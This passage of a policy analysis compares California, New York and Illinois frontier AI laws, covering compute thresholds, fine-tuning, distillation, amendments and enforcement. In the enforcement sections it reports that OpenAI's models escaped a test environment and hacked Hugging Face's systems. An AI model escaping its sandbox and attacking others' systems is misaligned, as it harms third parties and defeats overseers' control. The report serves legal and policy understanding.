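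Protections for unreleased weights against insiders and outsiders also apply during training, but they control access to the model rather than how the company trains it.

Further training of a released model can require a new transparency report if it produces a "substantially modified version". The Act leaves each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough. One company might publish a report after any fine-tuning that noticeably improves its model's hacking ability, while another might do so only when it gives a model a new name. The second company could release many small updates, each built on more reinforcement learning, without a new report. When a report is required, the company must publish it at deployment, after it has finished training that version.

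The business groups wanted the bill to say that a developer is not responsible for models that unaffiliated companies have substantially modified. The final text does not directly address this.

The only provision that mentions the time before training requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the Act's definitions every year. The department must consider whether a company could tell, before training or deploying a model, that it will be covered by the law. Knowing this would help the company plan, but the company would not have to do anything before training.

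SB 53 does not require approval to train a model, prescribe training data or methods, or order a developer to stop a training run. Under the five-way test, training determines whether the law applies, and the law's effects on training are mostly indirect.

### Development law or disclosure law

*Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025), the signing announcement, says the law installs "guardrails on the development" of frontier models. The law's text partly supports this description. A large developer must follow a framework that applies to all its frontier models, whether or not it has released them, and the framework must cover unreleased weights and internal use. The Assembly committee expected the bill to allow some scrutiny of the whole process, "from initial training of a foundation model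 all the way to post deployment".

The state learns about training only what a company's framework, assessments and incident reports describe. A framework that covered all ten topics but had no rules about pre-training could still comply. The committee called the bill "very light-touch".

Brookings treats SB 53 mainly as a disclosure law that avoids directly constraining model development. *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) similarly describes it as a way to hold developers accountable without "prescriptive mandates". Anthropic, which supported the bill, contrasted its disclosure requirements with the technical mandates proposed the year before.

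The Legislature's findings mostly support this view. There the Legislature describes the Act's purpose as more transparency, and adds that collective safety "will depend in part" on developers taking due care in development and deployment. SB 1047 included a duty of reasonable care, but SB 53 mentions due care only in its findings, which are not binding.

SB 53 is more than a disclosure law because it also makes a company's safety framework enforceable. A company that fails to follow its framework breaks the law even if it publishes an accurate account of the failure. The ban on retaliation also regulates how a company treats its staff, whatever it publishes. The framework has to cover unreleased models, but the company sets the rules for training them.

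### What the September 2025 amendments removed

The Legislature narrowed the bill on 5 September 2025, a little over three weeks before Newsom signed it. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry, and the committee's analysis also says the changes were meant to address opponents' concerns. The main ones were:

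| Subject | Earlier version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| Revenue threshold for large developers | $100 million | $500 million |
| General-purpose models below the computing threshold | Could be covered | Excluded from the main duties |
| Changes to who is covered | Regulations by the Attorney General | Recommendations to the Legislature by the Department of Technology |
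| Risk assessments for internal use | Public | Confidential summaries |
| Critical safety incidents | Some categories did not require harm | Most categories require harm |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Employees only |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

The amendments also added the good-faith exception for false statements and the exclusion for publicly available information. They barred cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so San Francisco, where OpenAI is based, could not add its own safety requirement for training runs.

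The committee did not list the removal of any approval process or rule about training methods among the changes. The September cuts mainly affected how much outsiders could learn about unreleased models and how well they could check companies' claims.

The loss of audits matters most here, because an auditor could have compared a company's training records with its framework. The Attorney General now has to rely on published documents, incident reports, whistleblowers and investigations. The removal of contractors makes this harder, because companies often hire outside specialists to look for dangerous behaviour before release. Singer and Phillips-Robins warned that the narrower definition of incidents might also leave governments with less information about future harms. A year later, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53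 had not covered a cyberattack by OpenAI's models during testing, and that the law's author, Senator Scott Wiener, considered this a mistake.

### Guidance and enforcement up to December 2026

Cal OES has set up a portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries. Its public page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, restates the Act's wording but does not explain what counts as internal use or how detailed a summary should be.

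From January 2027, OES must report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower complaints. Both reports will use anonymized and combined information, so readers may not be able to tell which company had a problem or whether it occurred during training. The underlying incident reports are closed to public records requests (CalMatters, 2025). The Department of Technology's first recommendations on the Act's definitions are due by 1 January 2027.

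In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) list several choices California still has to make in implementing SB 53, including how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. They see the law as an application of the working group's "trust but verify" approach that will produce evidence for later laws, and they think California needs to build its capacity to evaluate models.

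OpenAI has asked California for a duty that would apply during training. The company had lobbied against SB 53, according to Tran. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it changed its position after its models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the proposal, which would require developers to monitor frontier models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and expose its confidential information. The current Act does not specifically require developers to do anything while a model is in training. The proposal would, though it would not restrict the training method.

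California appears to have brought no penalty case under SB 53 by the end of November 2026. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, but he relied on older, more general laws. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices, which can include breaches of other statutes, so SB 53 might still become relevant to the case.

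Bonta's complaint is partly about training. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while "experimenting with and training its models", and that it knew its models were dangerous when it tested them in an environment with exploitable weaknesses. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. The company also said it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the incident.

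Bonta wants a court order to make OpenAI change its practices, a remedy available under the general laws but not under SB 53's penalty section. If he wins, a judge could impose conditions on how the company trains and tests its models, even though SB 53 contains none. He is also asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, plus any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The $2,500 is far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million. No court had ruled on the claims when the suit was reported in November.

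## Who is covered: how the laws count training compute and fine-tuning

California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same two tests to decide who is covered. One is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The other is the developer's revenue, which determines how many duties the developer has.

### The four definitions

Each definition builds on the one before it. The California wording, from AGORA's copy of SB 53, is as follows:

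- A *foundation model* is an AI model "trained on a broad data set", "designed for generality of output" and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks". It must meet all three conditions. A model that only predicts the shapes of proteins would probably fail the second, however much compute its developer used.
- A *frontier model* is a foundation model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".
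- A *frontier developer* is someone who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to reach the threshold.
- A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

New York's amended RAISE Act repeats all four almost word for word. The Illinois General Assembly changed the third. In Illinois, the term covers anyone who trains or begins to train a frontier model with "computing power that meets" the threshold, and the definition omits the words "has used, or intends to use". Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the thresholds in the three laws "materially identical". The numbers are identical, but the difference in wording could matter to a company that fine-tunes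 someone else's model.

The revenue test counts all revenue, not just revenue from AI, and includes the revenue of affiliates. A new AI lab with no customers would therefore be a large frontier developer if a car maker with $50 billion in sales controlled it. The laws have no similar rule for adding up compute across affiliates. An independent lab with $200 million in revenue in 2026 and $900 million in 2027 would become a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028.

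New York's law applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research. Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* notes that SB 53 has neither limit. The geographical limit probably excludes few large developers, since a model that New Yorkers can use is arguably operating in the state.

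### When coverage begins

A company can become a frontier developer before it has a frontier model. Suppose a company starts a 100-day training run at a steady speed and plans to use 3 × 10^26 operations. In California and New York, it is a frontier developer from the first day, although the model doesn't pass 10^26 operations until day 34.

The gap could matter if an incident happens before training reaches the threshold. Suppose the unfinished model escapes the company's control on day 20, after only 6 × 10^25 operations of training, and someone is injured. The company must report critical safety incidents that involve a "frontier model", and a literal reading of "was trained" would exclude this one. However, the definition of frontier developer uses "frontier model" for a model whose training has just begun, so the term presumably includes models still being trained toward the threshold.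 Courts must also construe SB 53 "liberally" to achieve its purposes. A court would therefore probably expect a report, but the company could use the wording to argue otherwise.

If a company planned to stop training at 8 × 10^25 operations but then decided to continue to 1.2 × 10^26 because the results were good, it would become a frontier developer when it made that decision. Evidence of the change in plan would be mostly internal, such as budgets, reservations of computing time and research plans.

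The Illinois definition doesn't mention intention, but it includes a person who "initiates" training. That word would add little if the law covered a company only after it crossed the threshold, so Illinois probably also covers a company from the start of a training run.

### Estimating training compute

Developers usually estimate the compute for a pre-training run with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

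Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the small fragments of text it learns from. Processing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many, or four more per parameter. Multiplying the total of six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives the estimate for the whole run.

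The formula works best for ordinary language models. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, so the developer should count only the active ones. Very long inputs add work that the formula leaves out. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so the hardware performs more operations than the formula predicts. The laws don't specify whether these repeated operations count.

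The laws also count every operation equally, although chips can perform low-precision calculations much faster and more cheaply than high-precision ones. Two companies could therefore pay very different amounts for the same 10^26 operations.

### Four cases

The table gives the most likely result in each case.

| Case | Training compute | Is it a frontier model? | Is the company a frontier developer? |
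|---|---|---|---|
| (a) A model with 1 trillion parameters, trained on 16.7 trillion tokens | About 1.0 × 10^26 | Yes, if the estimate is right | Yes, if the estimate is right |
| (b) A model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, plus 5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning by the same company | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| (c) Another company's open model, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, plus 10^23 of fine-tuning | 2.001 × 10^26 | Probably | Probably not in California or New York; less clear in Illinois |
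| (d) A small model distilled from a frontier model | About 10^23 | Probably not | Not because of this model |

In case (a), the formula gives 6 × 10^12 × 16.7 × 10^12, or 1.002 × 10^26, which is only 0.2% above the threshold. With 16.6 trillion tokens, it gives 9.96 × 10^25, just below the threshold. Since the formula isn't accurate to within 1%, the company would need records from the actual run to know which side it was on. If the run fell just short, even a modest amount of fine-tuning afterwards could put the total over the threshold.

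The model's design matters much more. If the model had a trillion parameters but used only 50 billion of them for each token, the estimate would fall to about 5 × 10^24, a twentieth of the threshold. So a model's advertised size does not show whether the laws apply.

Case (b) shows why the laws count training cumulatively. Neither stage reaches 10^26 operations, but the two together do, and the model crosses the threshold four-fifths of the way through the reinforcement learning. Without this rule, a company could avoid the laws by dividing its training into stages. If the company released the model after pre-training and added the reinforcement learning through updates, one of those updates would be the first version of the model above the threshold. The company would then have to publish a transparency report for a product that might look much the same to customers.

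How the company counts its reinforcement learning could change the result. Only some of the compute in this stage goes into adjusting the model's weights, because the model spends much of the stage producing attempts. If the company left out the attempts, and they took half of the 5 × 10^25 operations, its total would be only 8.5 × 10^25. But leaving them out would be hard to defend, because the definition includes "computing for" reinforcement learning as a whole, and the attempts are an essential part of it.

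### Fine-tuning another company's model

Case (c) is more common, since many businesses adapt open models for their own use. The fine-tuned model is probably a frontier model because its original training run already exceeded the threshold, and the definition doesn't exclude runs by other companies.

Whether the firm is a frontier developer is a separate question, which in California and New York depends on how much compute "the person has used, or intends to use". The firm has used 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the threshold. If the original developer's compute also counted as the firm's, those words would have almost no effect. The Legislature's findings also support counting only the firm's own compute, because they include the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

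A regulator could argue, however, that the original training also counts towards the firm's total. The definition of frontier developer refers back to the "technical specifications" of a frontier model, which include the rule on cumulative counting. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, gives the example of Airbnb, which makes extensive use of Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tuned Qwen for customer service, it might technically qualify as a frontier developer even though it does nothing to advance AI capabilities. The particular Qwen model would have to be at or near the compute threshold, but the same could happen with any sufficiently large open model.

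Lawfare also warns that under the narrower reading, companies such as Cursor and Harvey, which build AI products for programmers and lawyers, could fine-tune open models and offer capabilities close to the frontier with little oversight. Lawfare suggests counting all the compute behind a model while limiting which companies count as frontier developers.

The narrower reading leaves another gap. Suppose one company trains an open model with 6 × 10^25 operations, and an unrelated company adds 5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The resulting model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train, so it may well be a frontier model. But neither company passed the 10^26 threshold with its own training, so California and New York might have a frontier model with no frontier developer responsible for it.

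Two subsidiaries of the same company would have more trouble using this gap in New York and Illinois, where the definition of "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert". California's SB 53 doesn't include that definition, but a court there might still treat the subsidiaries as one developer if they had split the training to avoid the law.

Illinois's law is harder to interpret. On one reading, it covers the firm in case (c) only if the firm itself uses enough compute to meet the threshold, as in California. On another, fine-tuning "a frontier model" counts as training one, and the original run's compute meets the threshold. Thompson Coburn's *Illinois’s New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says the law isn't aimed at the tools that most businesses build or customize in-house. That is probably the law's intent, but the definition contains no exception for such tools.

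On 19 May 2026, Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026). Under this amendment, the original developer would not count as the frontier developer of a version modified by an unaffiliated person, and the person who modified it would count only "if that person meets the requirements of this definition". On 21 May, she filed another amendment that deleted both provisions. The Senate adopted both amendments the same day, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

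The deleted text would not have settled case (c), because it relied on the same unclear definition. It would have helped the original developer more. All three laws require a frontier developer to report critical safety incidents involving "its frontier models", and it is now unclear whether that includes a copy that someone else has downloaded and altered. The deletion doesn't prove that legislators wanted original developers to be responsible for such copies. They may have thought the rule was unnecessary, or left the question to the courts.

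California's vetoed SB 1047 would have been clearer about case (c), because it set a separate threshold for fine-tuning, 300 times this firm's 10^23 operations.

The New York State Senate's first version of the RAISE Act would have made anyone who acquired full rights to a frontier model responsible for it as its developer. The current definitions have no such rule, so a company that buys only the weights and rights to a finished model, and never trains it further, does not seem to be a frontier developer.

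### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the answers of a larger "teacher" model. In case (d), suppose the developer trains a student with 8 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens that the teacher generated. Training the student takes about 9.6 × 10^22 operations, roughly a thousandth of the threshold.

A distilled student model may have learned many of its teacher's skills, but the laws probably don't treat it as a frontier model. The laws' cumulative rule covers changes to "a preceding foundation model", and the student is a new model with its own weights. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act expressly covered some distilled models, but the amended law does not.

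A regulator might want to count the compute the teacher used to write the training text. If the teacher used a trillion parameters for each token, writing 2 trillion tokens would take about 4 × 10^24 operations (two per parameter for each token, since the teacher isn't being trained). The total would still be about 4% of the threshold. The student would cross the threshold only if the regulator also counted the teacher's original training, and the definitions don't provide for that.

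The answer might be different if the developer made the student by removing parts of the teacher and retraining the rest. The student would then contain some of the teacher's weights, so it would be easier to describe as a modified version of an existing model. The laws don't specify how much of the original has to remain.

If the same company made both models, it would still be a frontier developer because it trained the teacher. Its framework would have to cover the teacher but not the student, and it would not have to publish a transparency report when releasing the student.

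### Failed runs, synthetic data and merged models

The definitions also leave open how to count compute when a company restarts training, because they refer to "the original training run" as if there were only one. Suppose a company abandons a faulty run after 4 × 10^25 operations, starts again with new weights and finishes the second run with 8 × 10^25. It has used 1.2 × 10^26 operations in total, but the failed run contributed nothing to the final model's weights. The better reading is probably that only the second run counts. If the company instead restarted from a snapshot of the first run, it should also count at least the operations that produced the snapshot.

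Synthetic data, or training material generated by another model, raises a similar problem outside distillation. A company might use 3 × 10^25 operations to generate practice problems and 8 × 10^25 to train a new model on them. The new model passes the threshold only if generating the problems counts as training. SB 53's list of what counts toward the total doesn't mention preparing data, so the company would have a good case for leaving those operations out. But they might count if the new model generated the problems during its own reinforcement learning.

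Developers can also merge models by averaging their weights. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 7 × 10^25 operations, then makes two fine-tuned versions that each add 2 × 10^25. Each version totals 9 × 10^25, below the threshold. If the developer merges them, the training behind the merged model totals 1.1 × 10^26 operations, counting the base model once, and the merging itself adds hardly any. The combined total seems the natural one to count, since the definition refers to the compute used to train the model, but its reference to a single "preceding foundation model" doesn't fit a model merged from two others.

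A large company can avoid most of these questions by counting all its compute and assuming the laws apply. The questions matter more to a company near the threshold that would prefer to stay below it.

### A test of scope

The compute threshold is a test of who is covered, not a limit on the size of a training run. Similarly, an employment law that applies to firms with more than 50 workers doesn't prohibit a firm from hiring a 51st.

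Such a firm might still decide not to hire, and a developer might similarly limit a training run. A company planning to use 1.05 × 10^26 operations could cut the run by 5% and stay outside the laws, probably with little loss in quality. It could also improve its data or have the finished model use more compute on each answer, since compute used to answer customers' questions doesn't count.

This incentive is strongest for a company with more than $500 million in revenue that has never trained a frontier model, because the full set of duties would apply as soon as it crossed the threshold. A smaller company has less to avoid, since it would mainly have to publish a basic transparency report and report incidents. A company that already has a frontier model would gain little by keeping its next model below the threshold, because it would avoid a transparency report for that model but still have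 to follow its framework for the others.

Competition pushes leading developers to exceed the threshold, because using more compute tends to produce better models. Writing a safety framework also costs very little compared with a training run of this size. The threshold may therefore affect a few runs planned close to 10^26 operations, but it's unlikely to change much for companies planning to use several times as much. Any effect would be hard to observe, because a developer that stays below the threshold doesn't have to explain why.

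### Criticism of the threshold

Critics of SB 1047 had already objected that compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. Singer and Phillips-Robins add that better training methods could produce more capable and riskier models with fewer than 10^26 operations. Their example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose latest models in October 2025 fell below the threshold. Tests by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation had indicated that these models were far easier to hijack, or to get to break their safety rules, than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. This shows that a model below the threshold can have weaker safeguards, but not that it could cause a catastrophe.

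A fixed threshold may also come to cover too many models. Singer and Phillips-Robins reported that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded it in October 2025, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a law firm's guide from July, still put the number at "only a handful", but cited projections of about 30 models by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The firm doesn't name the analysts who made these projections, which count models rather than companies, so one developer may be counted several times. If the projections are roughly right, many models above 10^26 operations in 2030 will be well behind the frontier.

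These two problems call for different solutions. Lowering the threshold would cover more of the efficient models, but also many ordinary ones. Crowell & Moring point out that the European Union's AI Act, which has a threshold of 10^25 operations, already covers more models than the state laws do. Raising the threshold would exclude older and weaker models, but also more of the efficient ones.

Outsiders also struggle to check whether a company has crossed the threshold. They can estimate its training compute from the size of the model, the amount of training data or the number of chips, but companies often keep these figures secret. The three laws do not require a developer to publish its training compute or have anyone verify it. A company that calculated 9 × 10^25 operations could conclude that it had no duties, and a mistake might be discovered only through an investigation or a whistleblower.

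SB 53's whistleblower rules bind only frontier developers, so they may not protect an employee who believes the company has undercounted its compute. The employee can rely on them only if the company is in fact a frontier developer, which is the point in dispute. California's general whistleblower law may protect the employee better.

### The revenue test and California's yearly review

The revenue test partly answers the concern about covering too many companies. As computing gets cheaper, a university spin-off or small startup might train a model above the threshold, but it would not need a framework or risk assessment summaries unless its revenue, or that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million. The test does not extend the law to capable models below the compute threshold, so a very rich company could train a dangerous model with 8 × 10^25 operations and, if it had no larger models,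 have none of SB 53's main duties.

California's other response is a yearly review by its Department of Technology of the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, first due by 1 January 2027. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* sets out the review's aims, one of which is that the definition of frontier developer should apply to companies "who are themselves at the frontier". That aim would be a reason to explicitly exclude businesses like the one in case (c).

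The department must consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, and take advice from academics, industry, open-source developers and government. It must aim for a simple test that outsiders can verify and that gives companies early notice that they are covered. These aims can conflict. A count of operations is fairly simple and companies can plan for it, but outsiders can't easily check it. A test of what the model can do might be easier for outsiders to repeat, but companies wouldn't have the result in time to plan a training run.

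The department can only recommend changes. Updating the definition of frontier developer would take new legislation under SB 53, although Lawfare describes the department as able to do it. Yearly reports in New York (due from 2028) and Illinois (due from 2029) may also recommend changes to those states' laws. None of the three laws automatically adopts another state's new threshold, so if California alone changed its threshold, the three would no longer match.

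The threshold could become more important if California adds duties that apply during training. On 18 November 2026, Newsom released expert recommendations that would require independent safety testing "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment", according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The recommendations would also let the state limit the use of AI models to design their own successors. If the Legislature adopted the testing requirement and kept the present definitions, a company would need to know before starting a training run whether it would exceed 10^26 operations, and whether reinforcement learning, synthetic data and restarts counted towards the total.

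## New York's RAISE Act, as passed and as amended

New York has enacted its frontier AI law twice. IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* reported that the Legislature passed the first text in June 2025, with a near-unanimous vote in the Senate. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December. On 27 March 2026 she signed S8828, which repealed the whole article and replaced it with one mostly in California's wording.

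The June text was due to take effect 90 days after signing, on 19 March 2026. The amendment that postponed the law to 1 January 2027 came eight days later, so the June text seems to have been formally in force for about a week. There is no sign that anyone tried to enforce it.

### A duty before training, dropped before the vote

State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the Senate bill in March 2025, and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored it in the Assembly. The first print, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), included a clause covering anyone who was not yet a "large developer" but who "sets out to train" a model that would make them one. "Before training such model", that person had to adopt a written safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy and send it to the Attorney General.

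A newcomer's protocol could omit the testing procedures required of other protocols, presumably because there was nothing to test yet. It still had to cover protections against critical harm, cybersecurity, the company's plans for meeting its other obligations, and the senior staff responsible. Under the five-way test, this was a duty of timing, like the ones in California's SB 1047, but much narrower. An established developer had no duty to meet before its next training run, since it needed a protocol only before deploying a model.

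It is also hard to see how anyone would have calculated a fine for a newcomer that violated the clause. The maximum penalty was 5% of the computing costs that a large developer had reported to the state, or 15% for later violations, and a newcomer would have reported none. The Attorney General could still have asked a court for an injunction. The second print, also from the New York State Senate, solved the problem by setting fixed maximums of $10 million and $30 million. It kept the duty before training but no longer required the newcomer to publish its protocol, only to send a redacted copy to the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services.

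The third print, which became the law that Hochul signed in December, has no such clause. It also lacks the yearly outside audits and whistleblower protections of the earlier prints. The first two prints defined critical harm as harm from a developer's "creation, use, storage, or release" of a model, but the third omits "creation", the word closest to training. Bills don't include reasons for each edit, so it's unclear whether the sponsors gave up on regulating training or were shortening the bill.

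### What the Legislature passed in June 2025

The passed text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), still had "the training and use" of frontier models in its title, but none of its duties had to be met before or during training.

A frontier model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. The developer had to price the final training run at average cloud rates on the day the run began. A large developer was a person that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data and technology policy, describes this as annual spending, but the bill sets no period. There was no revenue test, so a lab with no customers could have had every duty. But the definition covered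 only a person that "has trained" a model, so with the newcomers' clause gone, a company on its first large run would have had no duties until the model existed.

A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if its computing cost more than $5 million. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, $5 million buys about 5 × 10^24. The small student model in the previous section, trained with about 10^23 operations, would have cost roughly $100,000 and stayed outside the law. Most companies that distilled someone else's model would also have stayed outside it, because a company that spent $6 million on one student would still be far below the $100 million threshold for total spending. The rule mainly affected large labs that made cheaper versions of their own models.

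Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to:

- adopt a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy and send that copy to the state;
- record its safety tests and their results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests;
- put appropriate safeguards in place against an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

In *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act*, the law firm Baker McKenzie summarized this as "transparency on frontier model training and uses before deployment". That summary follows the heading of the bill's section more closely than its contents. The protocol had to describe protections, cybersecurity and tests, all of which a developer could have described without explaining how it trained the model.

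The strictest clause barred a large developer from deploying any model that would pose an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused through a weapon of mass destruction or by a model committing a serious crime without meaningful human intervention. A court would have had to decide whether the risk was unreasonable, which is close to the question it asks in a negligence case. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) nonetheless lists the prohibition under "strict liability", meaning liability without fault.

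"Deploy" had a wider meaning than it does now and included the developer's own use of the model for anything other than training, developing or evaluating it. As under SB 1047, the prohibition could therefore have stopped a company from using a dangerous model to generate training data for its successor, but not from training the dangerous model further.

### Why most of it went

| | First print, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Amended, March 2026 |
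|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on training | Safety protocol, for newcomers | None | Disclosure statement and payment, for large frontier developers |
| Test for the fullest duties | Over $100 million spent on computing | The same | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Distilled models | Covered | Covered above $5 million in computing | Not mentioned |
| Deployment at unreasonable risk | Prohibited | Prohibited | Not prohibited |
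| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of computing costs | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |
| Injunctions under the Act | Yes | Yes | No |

Hochul negotiated the changes with legislative leaders, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. She wanted New York's law to match California's, which Newsom had signed in September, to create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", a phrase quoted in Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. She signed the bill a few days after President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws, so states that regulated AI themselves were also under some federal pressure.

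The agreement may have expanded after the signing. The second Mondaq article, written shortly after the signing, described expected amendments that would replace the cost thresholds with a revenue test, lower the penalties and create an office in the Department of Financial Services. It still listed safety protocols among a developer's duties. The bill that lawmakers introduced on 6 January also removed the protocols and the ban on risky deployment.

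Some of the changes addressed industry complaints. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open-source AI, campaigned against the bill, arguing that developers would have to answer for "the actions of others, which they cannot predict or control". It objected to the ban on deployment. It also argued that reporting incidents within 72 hours was unworkable for open models, because the bill counted unauthorized use of a model as a possible incident and nobody can monitor every downloaded copy. It said that a developer would also have to assess every smaller model that anyone distilled from its own.

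The Alliance's complaint about reporting had merit, but its other complaints overstated the reach of the text that passed. That text covered a distilled model only if it cost more than $5 million. It held a developer responsible for another person's act only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, the act was a foreseeable result, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it. The sponsors had also made concessions earlier. In National Law Review's view, they had written the bill to avoid the criticisms of SB 1047, and it had no "kill switch" requirement. The amendments removed the ban on deployment and the distillation rule and narrowed the definition of an incident, but kept the 72-hour reporting deadline. The Alliance's campaign may not have caused these changes, since copying California's law would have produced nearly all of them anyway.

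The sponsors' case for the new text is in the findings of New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), Bores's companion bill to S8828. According to the findings, the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but "not all developers are providing information that is consistent and sufficient". On this account, the law makes this voluntary practice compulsory. That is a fair reason to require disclosure, but it does not explain why the state should no longer prohibit the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

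The new title includes "transparency and safety requirements for developers" and omits "training and use". But the new law addresses training more directly in one respect, because the Legislature copied California's definition of catastrophic risk, which includes risks from a developer's "development" of a model. The bill it had passed nine months earlier did not include the word "creation". A company's framework should now consider dangers that arise while a model is still in training, whereas the June protocol did not clearly have to cover them.

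### Where New York still differs from California

The framework New York requires covers the same ten topics as California's, but in more detail. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. For example, a company whose main protection against biological weapons is filtering its training data might write in California that it "applies data filtering where appropriate". In New York, it would probably have to explain what it filters and how it checks the result. Because the company must also comply with its framework, a more detailed description gives the state more to enforce, but it may also lead a cautious legal department to promise less.

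The RAISE Act requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. California allows 15 days. Under New York's deadline, a developer may have to report well before it has finished investigating.

New York also gives the state more control over reports about internal use. A large frontier developer that wants to send its risk summaries on a schedule other than every three months only has to inform California, but in New York it needs the office's agreement.

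That office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), is part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. It receives the incident reports and risk summaries, can pass them to other agencies, and can write regulations. California's equivalent bodies collect reports and send the Legislature recommended changes.

New York's penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, while California's maximum is $1 million for every violation. Both states' penalties apply only to large frontier developers. New York's law explicitly allows such a developer to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, while California's has no such provision, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. New York's law also has no whistleblower rules, so an employee who reported a dangerous training run would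 have to rely on the state's general employment law for protection.

The last difference is that New York's law covers only models with some connection to the state. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) found it unclear whether any developer would fall under one state's law and not the other's. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, tying the law to activity in New York may make it easier to defend under the dormant Commerce Clause, the US constitutional doctrine that restricts state laws that burden trade between states.

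### Section 1428: no development without a filing

Section 1428 forbids a large frontier developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York, even "in part", unless the company has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. California's law has no similar provision.

The Act does not define "develop", but the word must include training. "Deploy" covers giving the model to outsiders and "operate" presumably covers running it, so "develop" would add little if it excluded training. The clause therefore requires a company to prepare before it trains a frontier model. The large retailer in the earlier example, which starts its first frontier training run without preparing anything, could lawfully carry out the run itself in California. In New York, it would break the law by training the model, at least if it did part of the work there.

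The statement must give:

- the company's name and any other names it does business under;
- its main address and its offices in New York;
- its major owners;
- three people whom the state can contact.

Major owners are people who hold 5% or more of a privately held company, or held that much in the past five years, but only those who hold 50% or more of a publicly traded one. The list does not include the model, its data, its size or its safety tests, and the company does not have to disclose that it is about to start a training run.

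The Act also gives the office no power to refuse a complete and true statement, so filing one is closer to registering a business than to getting a licence. The first print of the bill, from March 2025, would have required a newcomer to have a safety plan before training a model, whereas the current law requires a large developer to provide a list of its shareholders.

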